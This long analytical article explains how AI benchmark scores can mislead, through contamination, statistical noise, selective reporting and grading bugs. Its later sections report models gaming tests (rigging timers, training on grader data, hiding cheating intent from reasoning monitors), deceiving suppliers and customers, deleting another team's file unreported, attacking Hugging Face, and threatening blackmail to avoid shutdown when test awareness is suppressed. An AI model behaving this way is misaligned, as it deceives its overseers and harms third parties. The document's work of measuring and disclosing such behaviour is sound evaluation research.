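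Developers also differ in how many attempts they count. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found three conventions in reported safety tests. Cybersecurity challenges used pass@12, which counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Tests of AI self-improvement often used pass@1, a single attempt, and multiple-choice questions on biology used consensus@32, which scores the most common of 32 answers.

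If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, its expected score is 20% by pass@1 and 93% by pass@12, because the chance of failing 12 times in a row is 7%. Its score by consensus@32 could be close to zero if it usually gives the same wrong answer. Pass@12 is a reasonable measure of what the model could do for an attacker who can keep trying, but pass@1 is more relevant to a customer who needs the right answer the first time.

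### Questions the model has seen before

Test questions get into training data easily because developers train on text from the public internet and people post benchmarks there. One Qwen model, for example, could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from memory.

Benchmark organisers usually guard against contamination by keeping the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on an earlier competition, describes a policy of reporting leading scores only on question sets that the organisers haven't published. Scores on public questions can be higher. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official results, which use hidden games. Contamination could explain the gap, but the hidden games could also be harder, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell.

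For a biology test in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies, on a task with unpublished RNA sequences. Dyno had already given the task to 57 specialists, so Anthropic could compare the model with people on material that neither had seen before.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the most quoted test of programming ability, had no such protection. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped using it. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or specific details of the problem, for some of the problems.

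OpenAI's audit also found that, of 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required the repair to be written in a particular way that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features that weren't requested.

The 59.4% means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. It doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that looked suspicious. A model that wrote sound repairs every time could still lose points on all 82. As scores rise well above 84%, a growing share of the passes must come from repairs that happen to fit faulty tests, which is much easier for a model that remembers the original repair from its training data. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points may therefore come partly from memory.

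### Mistakes in running the test

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported two errors of its own. The first was a bug in its tests of AI research ability that limited every model to a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of 200,000 tokens, even if the model could handle a million. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and replaced that model's scores.

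The second error was on Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions. The grading had marked some successful attempts as failures, so Anthropic warned that its new figures might differ from those it had published. In all 10 attempts at each challenge, Mythos Preview solved the 35 challenges that Anthropic ran.

Both errors could make an older model look weaker than it was. If a developer finds such a bug while preparing a new model and fixes it only for that model, the effect of the fix looks like an improvement in the model. Rerunning the old model with the fix, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, removes the false gain. Anthropic said the new scores didn't change its earlier decisions.

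The opposite mistake, marking failures as successes, is harder to catch. Developers tend to investigate when a strong model does badly, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3, and have less reason to look into a score that pleases them.

### How large a gain can chance produce?

Test questions are a sample of all the questions a developer might have asked. With a different sample, the same model would get a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one sample to another. For a model that gets a proportion p of n questions right, it is

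$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points. The model's true ability on questions of this kind could easily be from 76.5% to 83.5%, about two standard errors either way.

Now suppose a new model scores 83% on a test of the same size, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 1.8² + 1.7², or about 2.5 points. Two equally good models would differ by 3 points or more about 22% of the time, so without further evidence, a developer shouldn't claim that the new model is better. A 3-point gain would need about 1,300 questions to pass the usual significance test, which allows a 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real difference.

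A developer can do better if both models answered the same questions. Questions that both got right or both got wrong reveal nothing about which model is better, so a paired comparison looks only at the rest. Let b be the number of questions that only the new model got right, and c the number that only the old one got right. The gain is (b − c)/n, and if the models are really equal, its standard error is approximately

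$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The old model got 400 questions right and the new one 415, so b must exceed c by 15. Many pairs of numbers fit that description:

| Only the new model right | Only the old model right | Standard error of the gain | Chance of a gap this large between equal models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 | 1.0 point | about 0.4% |
| 65 | 50 | 2.1 points | about 20% |

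In the first row, the new model correctly answers nearly every question the old one did and some more, so the 3-point gain is convincing. In the second, the models have different strengths, and the gain may well be luck. The published totals look the same in both cases. The developer has both models' answers to every question and can make the paired comparison without further testing, but readers can't unless it publishes b and c.

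These formulas treat every question as separate evidence, which is sometimes wrong. In another test in the Mythos Preview card, models tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox web browser. Anthropic ran 250 trials, five from each of 50 groups of crashes. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so the trials were closer to repeated tests of two skills than to 250 separate tests. Anthropic noticed this and reran the test without those bugs. Mythos Preview stayed ahead, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had been spending its effort on the two bugs, which it could recognise as promising but could not exploit.

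Running each question several times reduces the error that comes from the model's randomness, but not the error that comes from the choice of the 500 questions.

Developers should apply the same standard to gains and losses. Fable 5.2 scored 64% on PhysicianBench, down from 68% for an earlier model, and thezvi reports that Anthropic called the drop noise. That could easily be right. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, an unpaired 4-point difference at this level is within the range of chance on any test with fewer than about 1,080 questions. Fable 5.2 also gained 4 points on HealthBench Professional, and a reader who accepts noise as the explanation for the drop should ask whether noise also explains the gain.

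A strict statistical test can also hide a real effect. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. According to Chan, the combined improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI instead treated the stages as five unrelated experiments and made the significance threshold five times stricter, a standard precaution against false positives. It then reported no significant effect. Chan objected that the stages were all parts of a single task.

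### Choosing which results to publish

Reporting the best of many noisy measurements can make chance look like an improvement. An Anthropic employee asked Claude Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After finishing the real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a lucky 7.473, about two standard deviations lower, as a new best. In 160 repeats of one measurement, the chance of at least one result that low is about 97%.

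A developer that tests many versions of a model and reports only the best does the same thing on a larger scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. It found that some companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4.

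If 27 versions of a model are equally good, the best score will on average be about two standard errors above their true level. If some versions are better than others, choosing the top scorer also selects for a better model, so part of the gain is real.

In its reply to the study, LMArena, the company that runs the site, said that private testing helps developers find the version people like best, and that a company which submits more versions does not treat the others unfairly. It also disputed the study's figures on how much voting data each kind of developer received. The first point is fair as long as the developer releases the winning version and people vote on it again, since the luck that helped it win won't carry over to new votes. In April 2025, Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one that had reached second place. The second-place version was an experimental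 one tuned for conversation, and the public version ranked far lower.

Developers also choose which benchmarks to show. OpenAI's 2024 launch post for GPT-4o included only six of the 10 standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the others. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4 from March 2023, although OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both models.

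Developers still choose which results to chart, although readers can now find more of the missing ones. thezvi described the charts for the GPT-6.2 models as "somewhat selected", with the remaining results one click away. Anthropic left several unimpressive Fable 5.2 results out of its main charts. On ProgramBench, for instance, Fable 5.2 scored 85.6%, while the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%. Anthropic still listed these results, so a patient reader can correct for the selection.

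Readers can't correct for failures that a company doesn't report. Before launching Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had solved open problems in mathematics. In *Two critical updates re*, Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, complained that OpenAI had not said which problems the model had tried and failed to solve, and had given "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that there had been failures. The omission doesn't make the proofs any less correct, but it prevents anyone from working out how often the model succeeds, or whether it succeeds more often than its rivals. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, matched about half of the results within a day using Fable, a model that was already on sale, which suggests that part of the achievement was choosing suitable problems.

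### What outsiders can repeat

Independent reruns would expose many of these problems. In July 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal harnesses or private evaluation methods. Others need a very large computing budget or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers.

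CAISS found similar practices across the industry. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors', but it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. The review also criticised how Anthropic presented declines in safety, which is a separate issue from whether its scores can be repeated.

By these criteria, the ARC-AGI-3 results are among the easier ones to check. ARC Prize publishes its testing software and a set of public games, and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score cost $4,100 to produce. Outsiders still can't rerun the official score, because the official games are secret, which protects against contamination. Readers therefore have to trust whoever holds the games, and that is easier when the holder is an independent organisation than when it is the developer. Opus 4.6's 427-fold speedup is much harder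 to check, because reproducing it requires Anthropic's experimental harness. Anthropic's AECI score is in between. The method is public, but most of the benchmarks are internal, and Anthropic says that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

Even a publicly available model can be hard to test. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a question, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal instead. They could count the refusal as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8, so two careful testers could publish different scores for the same model. Mythos 5 wasn't publicly available, so outside testers could not test it. For a time, nobody outside Anthropic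 could test either model because the company had shut both down for every customer in response to a US export-control order.

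## What if the score came from cheating or from harmful conduct?

A score that is repeatable and free of contamination can still mislead readers about how the program earned it. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average without finishing the race.

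The circling was a shortcut driver, which raises the score without the ability the score is meant to show. A harmful driver raises the score through conduct that hurts or deceives someone. The same act can be both. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

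Models often learn to cheat during training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives Gray Swan's explanation, which is that when a check decides the reward, the model may find ways to satisfy the check and leave the work undone. The same round of training may therefore make a model both more capable and better at cheating. Both changes raise its score, so a reader can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

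### Two new tricks in the Mythos Preview tests

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had cheated in two ways that were new to its tests of AI research ability. One task was to speed up the training of a language model. The test timed only one part of the program, so Mythos Preview moved the work to an untimed part and had the timed part look up the answer. Another task was to forecast a series of measurements. Mythos Preview found the data that the grader would use to check the forecasts and trained its forecasting model on that data.

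Anthropic's software checked the record of every run for cheating, refusals and technical faults, and Anthropic excluded runs that failed this check from the final scores. People also reviewed every run that achieved a top score. Reviewing the top scores is a sensible use of people's time because successful cheating tends to produce extreme results, but it is less likely to catch a model that accesses some of the test data and gets a good but unremarkable score.

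The effect of leaving runs out depends on how the developer combines the results. For the kernel task, Anthropic reports the best speedup from any run, so dropping the runs with cheating gives the same result as scoring them zero. For the language-model task, it reports an average speedup of 51.91 times. If the model had cheated in 2 of 10 runs and the other eight averaged 51.9, dropping the two would give a score of 51.9, while counting them as no speedup (a factor of 1) would give about 41.7.

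Anthropic didn't say how many runs it had left out, so readers can't work out the stricter figure. That figure mattered little, since the tests played no part in Anthropic's threshold decision. The disclosure is still useful to customers who plan to let the model optimise programs with only an automatic timer to check the results, because they now know that the model may rig the timer.

### Counting the cheated passes

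Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and passes 70, and the developer then discovers that it cheated on 15 of the 70. The previous model passed 50, all honestly. The new model's score depends on what the developer does with the 15:

| Treatment of the 15 cheated passes | Score | Gain over the old model | Share of the 15 the model is assumed able to solve honestly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as passes | 70% | 20 points | 100% |
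| Count them as failures | 55% | 5 points | 0% |
| Drop them and score the other 85 | 64.7% | 14.7 points | 64.7% |

The last column gives the guess behind each rule. The developer wants to know how the model would have done if it couldn't have cheated. If q is the share of the 15 tasks that it would have solved honestly, then

$$\text{honest score} = 55 + 15q$$

Dropping the 15 tasks means assuming they were no harder for the model than the other 85. That assumption is probably too generous in most cases, since a model has more to gain from cheating on tasks it can't do.

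By the same formula, the developer can credit 5 + 15q points of the 20-point gain to ability. The rest comes from cheating. Ability accounts for more than half the gain only if the model would have solved more than a third of the cheated tasks honestly. The developer can check this without new training by fixing the flaw and running those 15 tasks again. If the model solves 6 of them, its honest score is 61%, and 11 of the 20 points come from ability.

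Models also try to cheat in runs they fail. Suppose this happened in 10 of the 30 failures. If a developer drops every run with an attempt to cheat, 75 runs remain, 55 of them passes, and the score is 73.3%. This seemingly strict rule produces a higher score than counting successful cheats as passes. A developer that excludes runs for cheating should therefore report how many of those runs passed and how many failed.

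The runs in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) support an average score anywhere from 26.1% to 41.5%, depending on how cheating is counted. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges from Cybench, in a harness that included web search. When the prompt did not forbid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated, or tried to, in 33.0% of attempts. From these figures, excluding the cheated passes from the total would give a score of 30.9%, and excluding every attempt that involved actual or attempted cheating would give 39.0%.

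Some of that gap depends on what counts as cheating. Kouremetis counted searches for published solutions as cheating, although the first prompt had not ruled them out and a professional hacker might consider them ordinary research. He then ran the challenges with explicit prohibitions. The harshest prompt threatened automatic failure and told the models that someone was monitoring them, which alone may have changed their behaviour. Cheating fell to 8.5% of attempts. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and the instruction not to cheat led four to cheat more.

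Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. One, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), whereas Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes. The full paper, *Every Model Cheats* (2026), tested more models and flagged searches by their apparent intent, even if the model never downloaded a solution. The difference between the two percentages therefore doesn't measure how much more models cheat now. Kouremetis also pointed out that Anthropic had called Cybench saturated in the Opus 4.6 card, with pass rates near 100%, without reporting an audit for cheating. That is a fair criticism of the reporting, but he used a different harness, so his results can't establish how Opus 4.6 earned its passes in Anthropic's tests.

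### Is finding an exploit an ability?

Finding a flaw in a test can take skill, so a model that does so may deserve some credit. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that OpenAI's models became better at exploiting flaws in their tasks as they became more capable. In one of OpenAI's later hacking exercises, GPT-5.3-Codex set off an alarm, then deleted the evidence using a password that the organisers had accidentally left exposed. OpenAI had not intended that route, but real intruders do similar things, so the run is good evidence of hacking ability.

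Moving work outside the timed period, by contrast, shows that Mythos Preview understood the timer, but it is no evidence that the model can make training faster, which the score was meant to measure. An exploit usually demonstrates some ability, and the developer has to check whether it is the one named on the chart.

Exploits can also produce many passes with little skill. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built to attack eight benchmarks. It scored 100% on six of them without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it made every test report a pass. Those 500 passes are evidence of one discovery, which the researchers had designed the agent to look for. The experiment shows that the benchmarks would not have prevented this kind of cheating, but not that any published score resulted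 from it.

The right rule therefore depends on the claim. A faked pass is useless to a customer who wants working software, so a developer that advertises a success rate should count cheats as failures. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code, even though they disavowed such strategies when asked. In its reports on OpenAI's models that year, METR counted runs as failures if it found cheating. This probably understates ability a little, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

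When a developer claims that its model is too weak to pose some risk, the dangerous mistake is understating the model's ability. The developer should therefore count cheated tasks as passes, or fix the flaw that allowed the cheating and rerun the tasks. If the claim is about the model's honesty, the useful figure is the share of all runs in which the model cheated or tried to, whatever the outcome.

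No scoring rule can correct for undetected cheating, because it counts as a pass. If the developer in the invented example missed 5 of the 15 cheats, its strictest score would be 60% instead of 55%, and the gain would be 10 points instead of 5. OpenAI found that a second model could catch much of the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning, where the plan was often explicit. But when OpenAI trained the first model to avoid such thoughts, most of the cheating continued and the reasoning no longer showed the intent to cheat.

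Paul Christiano still considered this problem unsolved in November 2026. According to the summary of his lectures in Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A lower rate of detected cheating in a new model is therefore good news only if the developer's ability to detect cheating has kept up with the model's ability to hide it.

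### How often do models cheat?

In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published rates for 20 models. Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times, and recorded the share of runs in which the model cheated. Here is a selection, with the figures for the older Claude and Gemini models, Grok, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 taken from Faisal:

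| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from the same company can differ greatly, as Google's do. Differences near the top are less certain. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between it and Grok 4.7.

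An agent with only a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. This is why Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to prevent contamination. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to developers. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* mentions that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI's models took the first four places. These facts make a second source more valuable, though they are not evidence of bias.

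*CheatBench* (2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, covers ten categories of cheating, including some in mathematical research and office work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Muse Spark had the second-lowest rate, so any OpenAI model in the ranking had a rate of at least 39%. The ranking predates GPT-6.2 Astra, which may cheat less than OpenAI's earlier models.

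The tests also count cheating differently. For software tasks, CheatBench counts a task as cheated if the model cheats in any recorded attempt. A model that cheats in 10% of attempts would cheat at least once in five attempts 41% of the time, so this rule can turn a low rate per attempt into a high rate per task. A third test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 older models.

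All of these rates depend on how many temptations the testers provide and how obvious they are. CheatBench warns that a low score means only that the agent didn't take the opportunities the benchmark's designers planted. An ordinary benchmark may offer few chances to cheat, so nobody can correct Gemini 3.8 Flash's benchmark scores by subtracting 62.8%. But that rate does give readers a reason to ask Google how it counted any cheated runs.

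Cheating for a score can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

### A record profit on Vending-Bench 2

A model may have the ability that a test measures and still get part of its score by mistreating people. In Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, the model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026, with an average of $8,017.59.

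Some of its methods would get a human manager into trouble. It lied to suppliers and customers to protect its margins. After promising one customer a $3.50 refund, it considered not paying it, reasoning that every dollar counted. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test in which several models run competing machines, it also tried to get its rivals to fix prices. The ordinary test has no rivals, so price-fixing can't have contributed to the $8,017.59.

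Anthropic's launch post presented the record as evidence of long-term coherence, the ability to stay focused over a long task, and reported that Opus 4.6 had earned $3,050.53 more than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic described the misconduct in the system card's alignment assessment. It wrote that in a multi-agent test with instructions to pursue one narrow goal, Opus 4.6 was more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants than earlier models, including other companies' models. Andon Labs reported the record and the misconduct in the same article. Anthropic also disclosed both, but a customer who read only the launch post would have seen the profit and a flattering explanation for it, without the misconduct.

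In the model's defence, the business was imaginary, and Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The instructions didn't require it to be honest or obey the law. But a real business owner might easily write similar instructions, and would be responsible for the consequences.

It is hard to say how much of the extra $3,050.53 came from deception. The model would have had to keep about 870 refunds of $3.50 to make that much, so unpaid refunds probably explain little of it. Lies to suppliers could matter more, because a lower price saves money on every later order. The rules for cheated tasks don't help here, because there is no separate set of dishonest passes to remove, and the model uses money it gained by lying to buy stock that it later sells honestly.

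Andon Labs or Anthropic could estimate how much the model earned through deception by running the test again with an instruction to stay honest and within the law. The instruction might also make the model more cautious in other ways, so the difference in profit would be an imperfect measure. It would still be better evidence than the difference between the totals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which could come from better focus or from greater willingness to lie.

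### GPT-4o and the approval of its users

OpenAI had a similar problem with a product already in public use. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

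OpenAI said in a post on May 2 that, before the launch, the model had done well in its standard tests and the small group of users who tried it in a controlled comparison had seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before the launch, and it released the model because the other results were good.

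The comparison could show that the update made people like the answers more. But OpenAI wanted to know whether the answers were better, and people may like an answer because it flatters them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training, so approval was a poor independent check on the result.

OpenAI was cautious in explaining the cause. It said the update combined several changes, including the new use of ratings, which had each looked beneficial alone but together might have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably worsened the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also said ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased it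 generally.

This account is plausible. OpenAI's evidence was a before-and-after comparison and its engineers' judgement, so words like "believe" and "might" are appropriate. If the changes did harm only in combination, testing them one at a time would have missed the problem. OpenAI could check the explanation by training the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and comparing how sycophantic the two versions are. It could not have done this with its standard pre-launch checks, because none of them measured sycophancy.

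## Did the model become safer, or better at recognising tests?

When a new model misbehaves less often in tests than the old one did, its developer usually calls it safer, but users benefit only if it also behaves better outside the tests. The model may have become less inclined to lie, cheat or help people do harm. Or it may have kept the same inclinations and learned to recognise more of the tests, so that it behaves well during them. The tests may also miss the harm altogether, as OpenAI's pre-launch checks missed GPT-4o's flattery. All three explanations can be partly true of the same model, and readers can't tell them apart from the published rate.

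### Suppressing recognition and testing again

A developer can estimate how much test recognition contributes to a model's safer behaviour by making recognition more or less likely and repeating the test. To reduce recognition, the developer can delete remarks about testing from the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there, or weaken the patterns inside the network that represent ideas such as "this is fake". The developer can also increase recognition by telling the model that it is in a test.

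In a hypothetical example, an old model misbehaves in 20% of test runs and the new one in 5%. When the developer suppresses the new model's recognition of tests, its rate rises to 11%. So 6 of the 15 percentage points of improvement, or 40%, depended on the model recognising tests. The other 9 points remain with recognition suppressed, so they are better evidence that the model became safer.

This calculation assumes that suppressing recognition would have made no difference to the old model. The developer has to test the old model in the same way, because the answer can change a great deal:

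| Old model's rate with recognition suppressed | New model's rate with recognition suppressed | Improvement that remains | Share of the 15 points that came through recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11% | 9 points | 40% |
| 22% | 11% | 11 points | 27% |
| 26% | 11% | 15 points | 0% |

If the old model's rate rises to 26%, recognition makes both models look 6 points better than they are, but all of the improvement between them is real. A developer that runs the experiment only on its new model can't tell which row applies.

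Suppression must also have no side effects. Weakening patterns inside a network could confuse the model or make it gullible. A model that can't represent the idea that an email is fake might believe a threat that it would sensibly doubt in a real office. The developer can look for such effects by weakening unrelated patterns by the same amount and seeing whether misbehaviour also rises.

Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attack may be an example, since the model often described its environment as simulated. In such cases, suppressing recognition would lower the measured rate of harmful behaviour, and the model would be safer in use than in the test.

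The Hawthorne study steered models towards or away from awareness of being tested and measured how their behaviour changed. This was possible because the models were open-weight, so anyone could download and alter them. With a closed model such as Claude or GPT, only the developer and people it gives access to can do this. Everyone else can change the prompt and watch what the model does.

### OpenAI's training against scheming

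In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published one of the clearest attempts to deal with this problem. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Because nobody can observe an agenda directly, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

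Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles ban covert actions and strategic deception, and tell the model to assume that a doubtful case breaks the rules. Other researchers independently built more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training. In these tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction.

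The researchers then edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being in a test, and less common when they inserted them. The anti-scheming training had also made the models more aware of tests, so some of the thirtyfold reduction could have come from the models recognising tests, as OpenAI acknowledged. Its post gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a reader can't work out how much of the reduction came from recognition, as in the invented example. The edits also affect only the test awareness that a model writes down.

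A separate test suggests that the training helped somewhat in ordinary use. OpenAI has a set of conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, including cases where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. In these conversations, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a fall of 55%, compared with about 97% in the scheming tests. If the training had taught the models only to spot artificial scenarios, it should have made little difference to realistic conversations.

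OpenAI measured the two kinds of deception by different methods and warned against comparing them directly. The gap between 55% and 97% is therefore not clear evidence that recognising tests inflated the larger figure, although one would expect such a gap if it had. OpenAI said it did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller, and gave awareness of testing as one possible factor.

Awareness also increased during ordinary reinforcement learning aimed at making models more capable. A developer might therefore see misbehaviour fall from one model to the next without doing any new safety work. If it had introduced a new safety method between the two, it could easily credit that method for the fall.

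### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the same month, Anthropic reported considerable, in some cases dramatic, improvements in safety. Anthropic also ran automated audits, in which another AI model put Sonnet 4.5 through a range of situations, and reported that in about 13% of the transcripts Sonnet 4.5 refused to play along or remarked that it was in a test.

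The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, saw the same thing. In its scenarios, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked it to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models. The higher rate may therefore come mostly from the model voicing its suspicions more readily, and less from it detecting tests better.

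Apollo found that the early version used strategic deception in none of its tasks, while comparison models did so up to 12% of the time. In at least some cases, the model was also more honest when its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested. That correlation doesn't prove that awareness caused the honesty, because a crudely written scenario may be both easy to recognise and easy to resist. Apollo said it could not rule out that awareness explained some of the low deception rate.

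Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found patterns inside the model for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and that these had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested accounted for "a portion, but not all" of the improvement.

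That causal claim is modest and rests on the right kind of intervention. If Anthropic compared the altered Sonnet 4.5 with earlier models whose ability to recognise tests was intact, the comparison was also biased against Sonnet 4.5, which makes the "not all" more convincing. "A portion" could mean anything from a small part to nearly the whole.

Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, and didn't think the model was trying to deceive anyone. The test would overstate good behaviour in either case. Transformer quotes Anthropic calling the influence of test recognition on behaviour "problematic" even if the mechanism is benign.

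In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi replied to the sceptics that some tests give the model too little context to distinguish them from identical situations it could meet in real use. Sonnet 4.5 improved on those tests as well, so he doubted that recognition was the main cause of its better results. He still thought it had some effect in many places, including some where Anthropic hadn't raised the issue.

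Single harmful requests are probably hard to recognise as tests, since a real user could send the same words. Sonnet 4.5 gave a harmless response to 99.29% of them, compared with 98.22% for Sonnet 4, so its failure rate was 60% lower. This is good evidence about how the model handles direct requests for harmful help, but much weaker evidence about whether it would sabotage its employer's work, because tests of sabotage need an elaborate setting that a model can recognise as a test.

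Anthropic's evidence from real use suggests that Sonnet 4.5 is no worse than earlier models, but gives less support to the claim that it is safer. While Anthropic's staff used Sonnet 4.5 for everyday programming, an older model reviewed about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions and found no increase in concerning behaviour compared with earlier models. This is reassuring about hidden dangers, but Anthropic didn't report a decrease either. Concerning actions were already so rare that even a large improvement would have been hard to see.

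According to the card, Anthropic expected the model's increased suspicion to be related to its safety training, which had expanded to cover behaviour broadly similar to some of what the audits tested. If so, this was a milder version of the contamination problem, in which the model learned what a test looks like from practice on similar material rather than by memorising the questions.

In July 2026, Anthropic re-examined Sonnet 4.5 using a newer method for reading its internal concepts. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes a scenario in which the model handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. When the researchers turned off patterns such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it sometimes made the threat.

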